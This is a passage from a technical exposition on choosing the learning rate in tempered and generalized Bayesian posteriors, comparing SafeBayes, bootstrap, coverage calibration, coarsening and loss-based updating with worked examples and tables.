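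With 100 data points, this requires computing 2,500 posteriors. In linear regression each one has a formula, so this takes little computation. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, point out that SafeBayes becomes infeasible with hundreds or thousands of points if each fit takes hours.

The unusual step is the third. Bayesians often set an unknown constant by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior and model together gave to the data. By the chain rule of probability, minus its logarithm is the total log-loss from predicting each point with the whole posterior average. Applied to η, the two criteria are

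marginal likelihood: Σ −log E[ f_θ(yᵢ) ]

SafeBayes: Σ E[ −log f_θ(yᵢ) ]

where E averages over the tempered posterior from the points before yᵢ. Only the order of the logarithm and the expectation differs. By Jensen's inequality the SafeBayes total is never the smaller of the two, and the difference is called the mixability gap. It is zero when all the hypotheses with posterior weight give the new point the same probability.

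For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the mixture of the 80% and 20% hypotheses has a lower log-loss than the 80% hypothesis alone, 0.67 against 0.78. But if one of the two is drawn at random with the same weights and predicts alone, the expected loss is 0.87. The marginal likelihood uses the mixture's loss and so favours the mixture, while SafeBayes uses the expected loss of the random draw and so favours the 80% hypothesis.

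In the regression experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing η by marginal likelihood gives a value close to 1, which leaves the problem unsolved. The SafeBayes total over the first 100 points, averaged over 30 runs, was lowest at an η near 0.4. They saw the same contrast when all 50 covariates were always in the model. In that version, 1/η acts as the penalty in ridge regression, which shrinks the covariate weights. Choosing the penalty by marginal likelihood gave the best results of all when the model was correct and terrible ones when it was wrong. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from all the others, worked well for choosing η with squared error but failed badly with log-loss.

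To explain where the minimum falls, they split the SafeBayes total into two parts. One is

−(1/η) log E_prior[ Π f_θ(yᵢ)^η ]

If the prior gives the pseudo-true hypothesis a probability π, this part is at most that hypothesis's total log-loss plus (1/η) log(1/π). It falls as η rises, because the prior has less influence. The other part is a version of the mixability gap, the extra loss from predicting with single hypotheses. It stays small below the critical rate and can grow quickly above it. In the experiment, it rose sharply at about η = 0.5, so the best compromise was just below that value.

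A large cumulative gap also suggests that the model is wrong, even when the posterior looks certain. Suppose a coin is fair and the only hypotheses are again 20% and 80%. Both are equally bad, yet the posterior often puts nearly all its probability on one of them. The favoured hypothesis changes whenever the majority switches between heads and tails. Each switch adds to the gap, which Grünwald and van Ommen expect to grow roughly as √n over n tosses. They prove, under idealized conditions, that someone who trusts the model and prior should expect the gap to grow only as a power of log n.

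The theoretical guarantee for SafeBayes dates from the 2012 paper. As Grünwald and van Ommen restate it, the prior must put enough probability near the pseudo-true parameter, and the ratio of the densities that any two hypotheses give an outcome must be bounded. Then, at the selected η, the total posterior probability of hypotheses that are worse than the best by any fixed amount of KL divergence goes to zero. Gaussian regression violates the bound on density ratios, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment that made the method known. The theorem also applies to the average of the posteriors after 1, 2, ..., n points, not to the posterior after all n points, which is what people normally report. Grünwald and van Ommen think both restrictions come from the method of proof, and averaging made little difference to SafeBayes in their simulations. The later theorem of de Heide and colleagues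 allows Gaussian noise, but it covers suitable fixed values of η, not the value an algorithm picks.

### Matching information, spread or coverage

Other methods choose η so that some feature of the posterior equals a target. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, match the amount of information gained from an observation. They measure it by the squared difference between the slopes of the log posterior and the log prior, averaged over the prior. Tempering multiplies that difference in slopes by η, and so multiplies the information by η². They therefore set

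η² = (expected gain if the fitted model were true) / (average gain on the real data)

If real observations are more extreme than the model expects, they move beliefs too far and η comes out below 1.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, use a bootstrap, a way of estimating how much a result would vary across new data sets. Their version gives every data point a random weight, finds the parameter with the lowest weighted loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the fitted values reflects the actual variability of the data, and they choose η to give the posterior a comparable spread in large samples. With one parameter, η = J/V, where J is the average curvature of the log-loss at the pseudo-true parameter and V is the variance of its slope there. If the model is correct, J and V are equal, so η = 1. With several parameters,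 J and V are matrices, and the method has to reduce them to a single number.

Syring and Martin, in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015), try to choose the learning rate η so that a 95% credible region, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, also contains the pseudo-true parameter in 95% of repeated data sets. Since there is only one real data set, they resample it with replacement and count how often the region from a resampled data set contains the estimate from the original one. If it does so less than 95% of the time, they lower η to widen the regions, and if it does so more often, they raise it. In one example with 100 data points and 200 resampled data sets, this took under five seconds on a desktop computer, but it is slow when every posterior needs a long simulation.

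Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, gets a similar answer with much less computation. For one quantity, such as a regression coefficient, the posterior variance is about A/(ηn) and the true sampling variance is about B/n, so the two match at η = A/B. The infinitesimal jackknife estimates the sampling variance from a single posterior. When a data point's weight changes, the posterior mean changes at a rate of −η times the posterior covariance between the quantity and that point's loss. Subtracting the average rate from each point's rate, squaring the results and adding them up gives the variance estimate. Tanaka then multiplies the starting η by the ratio of posterior variance to jackknife variance and fits the model once more.

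This requires two posterior fits, whereas Syring and Martin's method needed a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 in Tanaka's experiments. Coverage was generally close to 95%, with intervals of similar length, but it was too low in some quantile regressions. In small samples, further updates helped only sometimes.

### A predictive check that cannot see η

Zafar and Nicholls wanted a way to choose η that needs little computation, because they were working with a model of how word meanings change over time that took too long to fit for most of the alternatives to be practical. They use a posterior predictive check, which tests whether the real data look typical of data sets simulated from the fitted model. If the model overfits, the real data have an unusually high likelihood. As η falls, the fit gets worse, until the real data's likelihood becomes unusually low. They pick the smallest η at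 which a test based on the log-likelihood doesn't reject at the 10% level. This improved predictions over η = 1 in all their examples. They call the work exploratory and say it is easy to construct cases where the method fails.

One such case turns out to be the Gaussian linear model. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proved that with a known noise variance σ² and a flat prior, the p-value of the check is

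P( χ²ₙ > RSS/σ² )

for every η, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and χ²ₙ is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom. The posterior mean is the least-squares fit at any learning rate, and a simulated data set always scatters around its own parameter with variance σ². Neither side of the comparison involves η.

If the noise variance is unknown and has the standard reference prior, the p-value does vary with η, but in the same way for every data set. The sample size, the number of coefficients and the grid therefore determine which rate is chosen, usually the smallest on the grid. In Le's simulations with 80 data points, that rate was 0.1, and intervals meant to cover 90% of new observations covered 97% to 99% and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as at η = 1. Strongly informative priors make the choice depend somewhat on the data, but Le argues that this dependence reflects conflict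 between the prior and the data rather than misspecification. The proof does not change the word-meaning results.

### Why the methods disagree

We can work out most of these choices by hand for the Gaussian model with the wrong variance. Suppose the model assumes a variance of 1, the true variance is 4, the mean is unknown with a nearly flat prior, and there are 100 observations. With learning rate η, the posterior for the mean is centred on the sample average and has variance 1/(100η), while the true variance of the sample average is 4/100. The two variances are equal when η is 0.25.

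| Criterion | Selected η | Real coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss of the averaged prediction (leave-one-out) | 0.003 | nearly 100% |
| Log-loss of a single draw (SafeBayes) | 1 | 67% |
| Information gain | close to 1 | 67% |
| Bootstrap spread | 0.25 | 95% |
| Coverage | 0.25 | 95% |
| Jackknife variance | 0.25 | 95% |
| Predictive check | rejects every η | none |

SafeBayes selects η = 1, four times the critical rate. After i observations, the expected loss of a single posterior draw is a constant plus ½[(y − average)² + 1/(ηi)]. The posterior has the same centre at every η, so lowering η only widens it and increases this loss. In the regression experiment, a smaller η improved the centre, and SafeBayes selected a small one. SafeBayes lowers the learning rate when that helps individual hypotheses predict, which is a different aim from getting the width of an interval right.

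The information criterion gives η² = (1 + c)/(4 + c), where c is the prior variance plus the squared distance between the prior mean and the true mean. A wide prior makes c large and η close to 1. Even a narrow prior centered on the true mean only lowers η to about 0.5.

Choosing the rate by the averaged prediction errs in the opposite direction, giving a rate that is too low. The predictive variance should be about 4, but the model's own variance is 1, so the rest has to come from a very wide posterior. In the regression experiment, the same criterion gave a rate that was too high. In both cases, it selected a posterior whose average approximated noise that no single hypothesis could describe.

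Estimates of scale can differ even for the same loss and data. *Bayesian inference for generalized linear models via quasi-posteriors* (2023) compares two estimates for a regression with one covariate x. The usual estimate is close to the unweighted average of the squared residuals, while the one based on Lyddon and colleagues' bootstrap weights each squared residual by x². In a one-covariate version of Grünwald and van Ommen's data, the easy points are at x = 0, so the bootstrap estimate gives them no weight. It is about 1/20, while the usual estimate is about 1/40. The bootstrap therefore gives half the learning rate that the usual estimate does, which is right for judging the slope because the easy points contain no information about it.

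### Wu and Martin's comparison

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, ran SafeBayes and the methods based on information gain, bootstrap spread and coverage on the same simulated data. They started with the Gaussian model above, using 1,000 data sets for each setting. All four methods did well when the assumed variance was nearly right. As the assumed variance became less accurate, coverage fell steadily for SafeBayes and the information gain method, while the other two stayed at 95%.

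The next test was a regression with four covariates. The model assumed constant noise, but the real noise was small when the first covariate was in its lowest 5%, moderate in the middle 90% and large in the highest 5%. In the most severe version, the standard deviations were 0.01, 0.10 and 1. The table gives the average η and how often the 95% region for all four coefficients contained the true values.

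| Method | η, 100 points | Coverage | η, 400 points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information gain | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Bootstrap spread | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Bootstrap matching fails here, which is surprising because it was exactly right in the simpler model. Its formula inverts an estimated matrix. In a sample of 100 points, about five very noisy ones dominate that estimate, which is probably why the method does so poorly and improves with more data. In the mildest version of the experiment, all four methods chose rates near 1, with coverage between 89% and 95%. With heavy-tailed noise, coverage ranged from 81% to 94% for bootstrap matching and stayed at 94% or above for the other three methods.

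No single η gives all four coefficients' intervals the right coverage in this regression. Tanaka's ratio A/B is about 0.27 for the coefficient of the first covariate, which the noise depends on, and 1 for each of the other three. Setting η to 0.53 gives the joint region the right coverage but makes the first coefficient's interval too narrow and the others too wide. *Location--Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) instead recentres the posterior and rescales it with a matrix, which can match a full target covariance starting from any η.

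Coverage calibration performed best overall, as Wu and Martin expected, since coverage was also their main measure of success. They didn't test prediction, and the average squared error of the estimated coefficients was practically identical across methods, so this regression couldn't show the advantage SafeBayes had with 50 covariates. They add that nobody had yet proved that coverage calibration achieves its target coverage.

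All four methods failed in a third test, in which Wu and Martin estimated how much a diagnostic measure must improve before patients are more likely than not to feel that a treatment has worked. They used a logistic regression whose assumed curve was wrong. In the worst case, coverage was between 73% and 75% with 100 patients and between 23% and 29% with 400. Coverage fell because the posterior concentrated around the wrong value, and more data only narrowed the interval around it. Changing η could not fix this, because η does not move the pseudo-true parameter.

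### When η itself depends on the data

Most theory treats η as a fixed number, but an η chosen from the data varies between data sets and can drift as the sample grows. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) ran five selection methods on regressions with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 points. In the misspecified version, the model left out a covariate that affected the outcome.

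With SafeBayes and leave-one-out cross-validation using squared error, η settled near a constant. Cross-validation with log-loss drove η towards zero at a rate of about 1/n when the model was wrong. This is probably because the missing covariate raises the noise variance from the assumed 1 to 2, and a wide posterior supplies the missing variance, as in the Gaussian example. Some methods, including a simple split into training and test data, also had a non-vanishing probability of choosing an infinite η, which puts the whole posterior on the best-fitting parameter.

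Ray and colleagues then proved that if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the tempered posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting parameter, no matter how η depends on the data. The product ηn acts as an effective sample size, which must keep growing for the result to hold. If η shrinks at a rate of 1/n, the whole data set counts for no more than a fixed number of observations, and the result fails in general.

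The posterior mean requires a stronger condition on η. In ridge regression, the prior biases it by about 1/(ηn), while the sampling error is about 1/√n, so the bias becomes negligible only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Ray and colleagues show that the same threshold applies much more widely. Log-loss cross-validation can therefore choose an η that fails both conditions on the kind of model tempering is meant to help.

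### What the data have to supply

None of these methods requires knowing the true density, but all of them treat the observations as a sample from the true distribution. SafeBayes uses each new point to test predictions from the earlier ones. Information matching compares the average gain on real observations with the average gain expected under the fitted model. The bootstrap formula uses the curvature and the variance of the slope at the pseudo-true parameter, both estimated at the best fit to the data. Coverage calibration uses resampled data sets in place of new ones, and Tanaka's method needs only the loss of each data point under draws from the posterior.

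Even a large sample is not enough to choose η correctly if the statistician misunderstands its structure. When the clerk wrote down every toss twice, η = 1/2 was exactly right. Suppose the statistician estimates the probability of heads on a continuous scale, still treating the entries as independent. The proportion of heads among the entries fits the model, so information matching gives η = 1. The bootstrap and jackknife methods also give about 1, because they resample or reweight single entries and so treat them as independent too. An extension of Tanaka's method reweights groups of observations and would give 1/2 with each pair of entries as a group, but the statistician has to know that the entries come in pairs to use it.

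## What tempering changes as data accumulate

In a regular model (roughly, one with a fixed number of parameters and a smooth likelihood with one main peak), a constant η affects the width of the posterior at every sample size, but its effect on predictions fades as the sample grows. This is partly why evaluating η by the intervals it produces can give such different results from evaluating it by its predictions.

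### A constant η changes the width and not the centre

In a large sample, the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic around its peak. Let θ̂ be the best-fitting parameter, n the number of observations and J the average curvature of the log-loss. With one parameter,

log-likelihood ≈ constant − ½ n J (θ − θ̂)²

Multiplying the log-likelihood by η leaves its peak at θ̂ and changes the curvature there from nJ to ηnJ. When n is large, the peak is so narrow that the prior barely varies across it, so the tempered posterior is close to a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(ηnJ). Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021) prove the general version in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*. With several parameters, J is a matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) and the posterior covariance is J⁻¹/(ηn), as if there were ηn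 observations instead of n.

Whatever η is, θ̂ approaches the pseudo-true parameter as data come in. Its variation between data sets doesn't depend on η either, and follows a different formula from the posterior covariance. The average slope of the log-loss is zero at θ̂, so θ̂ misses the pseudo-true parameter by roughly J⁻¹ times the average slope there. If V is the covariance of one observation's slope, the covariance of θ̂ is

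J⁻¹ V J⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because V sits between two copies of J⁻¹. In a correct model V equals J, so the sandwich reduces to the posterior covariance at η = 1. In a wrong model the posterior can be too narrow or too wide, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that the direction depends on the true distribution.

The two covariances agree only if V = J/η. A single η can therefore match all the parameters only when V is proportional to J, as *Location--Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* points out. Suppose a model estimates two means from 100 pairs of measurements and assumes that all errors are independent with variance 1. The true variances are 4 for the first measurement and 1 for the second. Matching the sampling variance requires η = 0.25 for the first mean and η = 1 for the second. Their sum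 has sampling variance 5/100 and posterior variance 2/(100η), so it requires η = 0.4. At η = 0.25, the interval for the second mean is twice as wide as it should be.

A single η can also fail when the model gets every variance right. If both true variances are 1 but the paired errors have a correlation of 0.5, the right η is 1 for each mean, 2/3 for their sum, and 2 for their difference. The matrix rescaling described earlier avoids this conflict, and in large samples it does so even when the starting η was chosen using the data.

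### Predictions stop depending on η

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that the choice of η hardly matters in large samples if the statistician only wants to predict the next observation. Their result applies to any fixed range of learning rates that excludes zero and infinity, such as 0.01 to 100. As n grows, the predictive distributions for all rates in the range approach the prediction from θ̂ alone in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

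The proof needs two main assumptions. Nearby parameters must give similar predictions, and the posterior must place all but an exponentially small share of its probability in a shrinking neighbourhood of the pseudo-true parameter. The model doesn't have to be correct, and the number of parameters may grow. The learning rate may fall towards zero, but no faster than log(n)/n.

In a simulation, McLatchie and colleagues drew 1,000 data sets from a standard normal distribution and fitted a normal model with an unknown mean, using learning rates from 0.01 to 100. Above a threshold that seemed to shrink like 1/√n, the distance from the true distribution was essentially the same at every η. They also derived the expected KL divergence from the truth to the prediction under a flat prior, which gives these values:

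| η | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0991 | 0.000074 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.000050 |
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.000050 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.000050 |

The model is correct, so the best learning rate is η = 1, but even with only 100 observations, η = 100 does almost as well. Because performance varies so little with η, searching for the best value is unreliable. When McLatchie and colleagues selected η by leave-one-out log-loss, they mostly got zero or infinity in small samples.

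The differences between learning rates vanished again when the simulation was repeated with heavier-tailed data, drawn from a Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. But the predictions remained some distance from the truth at every learning rate η, because no normal distribution with variance 1 has the shape of that t distribution.

Tempering the posterior can't fix this. In the earlier example with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4, the posterior adds only 1/(ηn) to the predictive variance, and for any constant η this term vanishes as n grows. McLatchie and colleagues mention a remedy by Wu and Martin, who temper each hypothesis's prediction as well as the posterior. Raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power 0.25 and renormalizing gives a normal density with the true variance of 4.

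### When the sample is too small

The theorem applies to large samples, but McLatchie and colleagues give two examples where η matters in small ones. In the first, the prior is a normal distribution centred on the true mean with a standard deviation of 0.25, which makes it as informative as 16 observations. With only a few data points, a small η predicts much better than η = 1 because it gives more weight to this accurate prior. The advantage disappears as the data outweigh the prior. The model is correct throughout, so a gain from tempering is not in itself evidence of misspecification.

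The second example shows why very large learning rates are risky. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time comes up tails five times in a row, which happens about 1% of the time, the best-fitting hypothesis is that it never lands heads. An infinite η then gives tails a probability of 1, while any finite η leaves some probability for heads. McLatchie and colleagues found that the choice of η still made a difference in some data sets of 100 tosses.

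In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, a learning rate η near 0.4 greatly reduced the error. This is a third case in which the sample was too small. McLatchie and colleagues tested a similar regression, in which half the outcomes came from a narrow distribution around zero, and found that η had little effect once the sample was large enough. But their model had only five covariates, while Grünwald and van Ommen's had 50 or 100. With n observations, p independent, standardized covariates and a flat prior, uncertainty about the weights multiplies the predictive variance by about 1 + p/(ηn). At n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, this adds 5% for five covariates and 50% for fifty.

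With so many covariates, hypercompression kept the standard posterior from concentrating in the first 100 points, so the theorem's conclusion didn't yet hold at η = 1. The advantage of a smaller η shrank once standard Bayes recovered, so the results are compatible. The effect of η depends on the sample size relative to the model's complexity, and a model that grows along with its data may never leave the range where η matters. Avella Medina and colleagues cite work by Bhattacharya and others on heavy-tailed priors in which the tempered posterior provably concentrates at nearly the best possible rate, while the standard one has no such guarantee. The theorem also doesn't apply to neural networks, which never meet its assumptions.

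### Conditioning on approximate data

A constant η can only postpone some problems. Suppose that adding a useless parameter lets a slightly wrong model reduce its average log-loss by 0.001. The total gain in fit is 0.001n, while Bayes' rule penalises the parameter by about ½ log n. Once n passes about 4,000, the gain exceeds the penalty and the posterior favours the larger model. With η = 0.5, this happens at about n = 8,000.

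Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, avoid this by letting η fall as the sample grows. They suppose that the model generates clean data X and that the statistician sees only a distorted version x. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the distribution of X lying within a KL divergence R of the distribution of x, whereas standard Bayes conditions on the false claim that X equals x. Since R is unknown, they give it an exponential prior with mean 1/α, so the probability that R exceeds r is exp(−αr).

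In a large sample, clean data from hypothesis θ look almost exactly as θ predicts. The probability that they lie within R of the observed data is then close to

exp( −α D(θ) )

where D(θ) is the KL divergence from the distribution of the observed data to θ's predictions. Apart from a constant, D(θ) is minus the average log-likelihood, so this expression is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power α/n. The ordinary likelihood behaves like exp(−n D(θ)), which lets even a tiny advantage in D(θ) decide the outcome eventually.

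In a small sample, the clean data also vary by chance. This adds a variance of order 1/n to the variance of order 1/α from the distortion, and the combined precision is of order 1/(1/n + 1/α). Dividing by n gives the learning rate

η = α / (α + n)

The effective sample size, ηn, is always below α. With α = 100, the values are:

| Observations n | Learning rate η | Effective sample size ηn |
|---|---|---|
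| 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 90.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 99.0 |

With little data, the tempered posterior is nearly the same as the standard Bayesian one. At n = 10,000, the statistician treats the sample as if it had 99 observations. In the useless-parameter example, the gain in fit would never exceed 0.1, far below the penalty for including the parameter.

Miller and Dunson illustrate coarsening with a fair coin whose tosses are misrecorded as 51% heads. The two hypotheses are that the coin is fair and that its probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. They set α = 1,250, which tolerates a distortion of about two percentage points. After 100,000 recorded tosses, their formulas give the fair-coin hypothesis a probability of about one in two million under standard Bayes and 0.96 under coarsening. If the records showed 56% heads, the coarsened probability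 would be 0.004, so coarsening still rejects a hypothesis that is clearly wrong.

Miller and Dunson tested the method on sorting blood cells into populations, using measurements of individual cells. They modelled each population as a Gaussian, though the real ones have irregular shapes. In one sample of 23,377 cells, an expert had identified three populations, but standard Bayes typically used 13 sizeable clusters to fit them. Across six test samples, coarsening raised the average agreement with the expert from 0.53 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

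The coarsened posterior never concentrates on one value. With α = 100, a uniform prior and 60% heads, the posterior standard deviation of the heads probability stays near 0.05 no matter how many times the coin is tossed. Ray and colleagues show that in standard models of this kind, the limiting posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior and is not generally normal. The choice of α also affects predictions however much data accumulate, so the theorem of McLatchie and colleagues doesn't apply. Miller and Dunson consider the lack of concentration a strength, because additional distorted data cannot reveal what the clean data were. But if α is too small, the posterior favours models that are too simple and gives intervals that are too wide.

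### What justifies a value of α

One way to justify a value of α is to estimate how wrong the model is likely to be, since 1/α is the expected KL divergence. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, gives a formula for regression. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model's mean is off by about δ, then α ≈ 2σ²/δ². In the simulation there, σ = 1 and δ = 0.2, so α = 50, but Miller and Dunson admit to "cheating" because they knew the true δ. They also describe α as roughly the largest sample size at which the model's errors would go unnoticed, which may be easier for a scientist to judge.

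Avella Medina and colleagues arrive at a similar formula from a different starting point. They ask which η brings the reported posterior closest, on average, to the posterior from a correct model, when there is some probability π that the model is wrong. In the simplest case there is one parameter, both posteriors have the same curvature J, and misspecification moves the centre by d. Leaving out sampling error, the expected KL divergence is

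½ [ η − 1 − log η + η n π J d² ]

which is smallest at η = 1/(1 + nπJd²). Avella Medina and colleagues assume that π shrinks like 1/n, so the best η is a constant below 1. If π stays constant instead, the formula becomes α/(α + n) with α = 1/(πJd²). For a model that is certainly wrong, this is σ²/d² in the regression case, half of Miller and Dunson's value. The two arguments agree on the shape of the rule, and both need the size of the error as an input.

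Whether η should change as data accumulate depends on the kind of error. The clerk's double entries count every toss twice, so η = 1/2 is correct at any sample size. A small bias in the records is negligible in ten tosses but decisive in a million, so η has to fall as n grows. A proxy reward has no obvious sample size, so it is unclear which case it resembles.

When the size of the error is unknown, Miller and Dunson suggest plotting how well the posterior fits the data against how complex its models are, for many values of α. As α increases, the fit often improves quickly and then levels off while complexity keeps rising, and they choose α near the bend. For the coin with 51% heads, the bend is at about 2,500, but values from about 1,200 to 4,000 give similar results. For a coin with 75% heads there is no bend, which suggests not coarsening.

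This is a sensible guide, but it can't establish that the model is wrong. A fair coin with biased records and a coin that really lands heads 51% of the time produce the same data and plot. Choosing α = 2,500 means deciding that a difference of one percentage point is probably an artefact, and that decision has to be based on something other than the data.

Labelled examples can provide such outside information. In the cell-sorting problem, Miller and Dunson chose α = 200 because its results agreed best with the expert's on six training samples. On the test sample with the worst result, however, α = 500 would have raised the agreement from 0.67 to 0.94.

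A single α may also not suit every part of a data set. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) describes a test with two skewed clusters of equal size and a model that assumed symmetric Gaussian clusters. Coarsening performed well when the clusters were equally skewed. When one was more skewed, coarsening overfitted that cluster because the two needed different amounts of tolerance.

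## Updating on a loss instead of a likelihood

Tempering changes the weight of the log-likelihood, but with enough data a tempered posterior usually still settles on the pseudo-true parameter, which may not be the quantity of interest. Suppose a hospital wants to know the median waiting time in its emergency department. If it fits a normal distribution, the pseudo-true centre is the mean, and a few very long waits can pull the mean far above the median. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, proposed updating directly on a loss function that the quantity of interest minimizes.

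### The argument for an exponential

Let l(θ, x) be the loss from the value θ when the observation is x. The target is the θ with the lowest expected loss under the true distribution. It is the median for absolute error, |θ − x|, the mean for squared error, and the pseudo-true parameter for the negative log-likelihood. The definition doesn't require a correct model, or any model. The median waiting time is a fact about the patients, so the hospital can have prior beliefs about it.

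Bissiri and colleagues then argue that new observations must change these beliefs somehow, and that the change can depend only on the prior and the loss. They add up the losses of independent observations and impose four main conditions:

- Updating on two batches in turn gives the same result as updating once on their combined loss.
- Ruling out some values of θ before the update gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards.
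- A loss that is equal for every θ leaves the prior unchanged.
- Raising the loss of some values, and of no others, lowers their total probability.

*A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information* (Bissiri and Walker, 2018) gives a short proof that nearly the same conditions require the update to be exponential. Ruling out values before or after the update gives the same result, so the odds between two values can't depend on which others are available. Suppose B and C have equal losses and A's loss is higher by d. Both before and after the update, the odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. The update doesn't change the odds of B against C, which is possible in general only if the posterior odds of A are proportional to its prior odds. The update therefore multiplies the prior odds by a factor m(d) that depends only on the difference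 in loss.

Two batches with differences d and e must have the same effect as one batch with difference d + e, so

m(d + e) = m(d) × m(e)

A higher loss must also lower the odds. The only functions that satisfy both requirements are m(d) = exp(−ηd) with η > 0, which gives the generalized posterior.

The proof does not determine η. One extra unit of loss can divide the odds by 2 or by 2,000, as long as it always divides them by the same number.

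The conditions exclude some updates that statisticians use. A cold posterior raises the prior to a power, so it changes the prior even when the loss is constant. Miller and Dunson's learning rate α/(α + n) conflicts with the batch condition. With α = 100, two batches of 100 observations count as 50 each, or 100 in total, if each batch's learning rate is computed from its own size, but a single batch of 200 counts as about 67. To avoid this, the statistician has to reduce the weight of the first batch when the second arrives.

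### Five waiting times

Suppose five patients waited 1, 2, 3, 5 and 30 minutes. The candidates for the median are the whole numbers from 1 to 5, with equal prior probabilities. Their total absolute errors are 36, 33, 32, 33 and 34, which give these generalized posteriors:

| Learning rate η | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
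| 1 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling η, so it moves the posterior down one row. Three minutes stays the most probable value, and the distribution narrows around it. With unequal prior probabilities, the centre could also move in a small sample, because the prior would have less influence. The target is the true median in every row. If the longest wait had been 300 minutes, every total would have risen by 270 and the table would be the same, but the sample mean would have risen from 8.2 to 62.2.

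The arbitrary scale matters when someone changes units. At η = 1, the odds of three minutes against two are e, or 2.7 to 1. If the hospital records the same waits in seconds and keeps η at 1, the odds become e⁶⁰. A log-likelihood has a fixed scale, so it doesn't have this problem. In large samples, the η that matches the posterior's spread to the sampling variation of the median is twice the density of waiting times at the median. For bell-shaped waits with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, that is about 0.08 per minute. The hospital doesn't know this density, so it has to estimate η with calibration methods like those described earlier. Changing the loss also doesn't help if a clerk enters every wait twice, because each absolute error then counts twice.

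Loss-based updating is most useful where a likelihood would require assumptions about quantities that are not of interest. Bissiri and colleagues studied the survival of 918 colon cancer patients with a loss that uses only the order of events, so they did not have to model how the underlying risk changes over time. They also grouped 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968, using squared deviations from group averages as the loss. The posterior favoured three groups of states and three periods, and showed considerable uncertainty about whether Virginia and North Carolina belong together. A conventional clustering algorithm would have returned one grouping without showing this uncertainty. But the strength of such conclusions depends on η. Two reasonable-looking calibrations gave 0.0036 and 0.0012. Bissiri and colleagues call this quite stable,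 but with equal prior odds, tripling η turns posterior odds of 10 to 1 into 1,000 to 1.

### When the result is an ordinary posterior

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian*, distinguish two kinds of generalized posterior. A belief posterior is a conditional probability about the world, derived from a joint probability model of the data and the unknowns. A decision posterior is a randomized choice rule that someone picks after seeing the data to balance expected loss against departure from a default, much as a tilted policy balances reward against departure from its reference.

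They show that a generalized posterior agrees with ordinary Bayes for every possible observation exactly when

l(θ, x) = −(1/η) log p_θ(x) + c(x)

where p_θ is a likelihood and c(x) depends on the data alone. The proof compares the two formulas. They give the same posterior only if exp(−η × loss) and the likelihood differ by a factor that doesn't involve θ and so cancels.

This leads to a practical test, which is to compute

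A(θ) = ∫ exp(−η l(θ, x)) dx

If A(θ) is finite and the same for every θ, dividing by it gives a valid likelihood. If A(θ) still varies once any loss term that depends only on the data is removed, the update is usually not ordinary Bayes. Such a term can make A(θ) vary without changing the posterior, as happens when x² is added to the absolute error.

McAlinn and Takanashi's counterexample is a loss for an unknown scale σ, equal to the sum of y²/(2σ²) over the observations. This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood without its n log σ term. For one observation, A(σ) is σ√(2π/η), which grows with σ. Multiplying by a factor that depends only on the data can't fix this, because exp(−ηy²/(2σ²)) increases with σ at every non-zero y, and one probability density can't exceed another everywhere. The loss is also a poor one for estimating a scale, since it always falls as σ grows. Absolute error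 capped at 10 minutes is a more sensible loss that also fails the test, because exp(−η × loss) never falls below a fixed positive number and its integral is therefore infinite.

Uncapped absolute error passes the test because A(θ) = 2/η for every θ. The hospital's posterior is therefore the ordinary posterior under a Laplace model, in which the density falls exponentially on both sides of the median. Doubling the loss halves the model's spread. The hospital has no reason to believe this model, which even allows negative waiting times. Passing the test shows that some likelihood gives the same posterior, but not that anyone believes the corresponding model.

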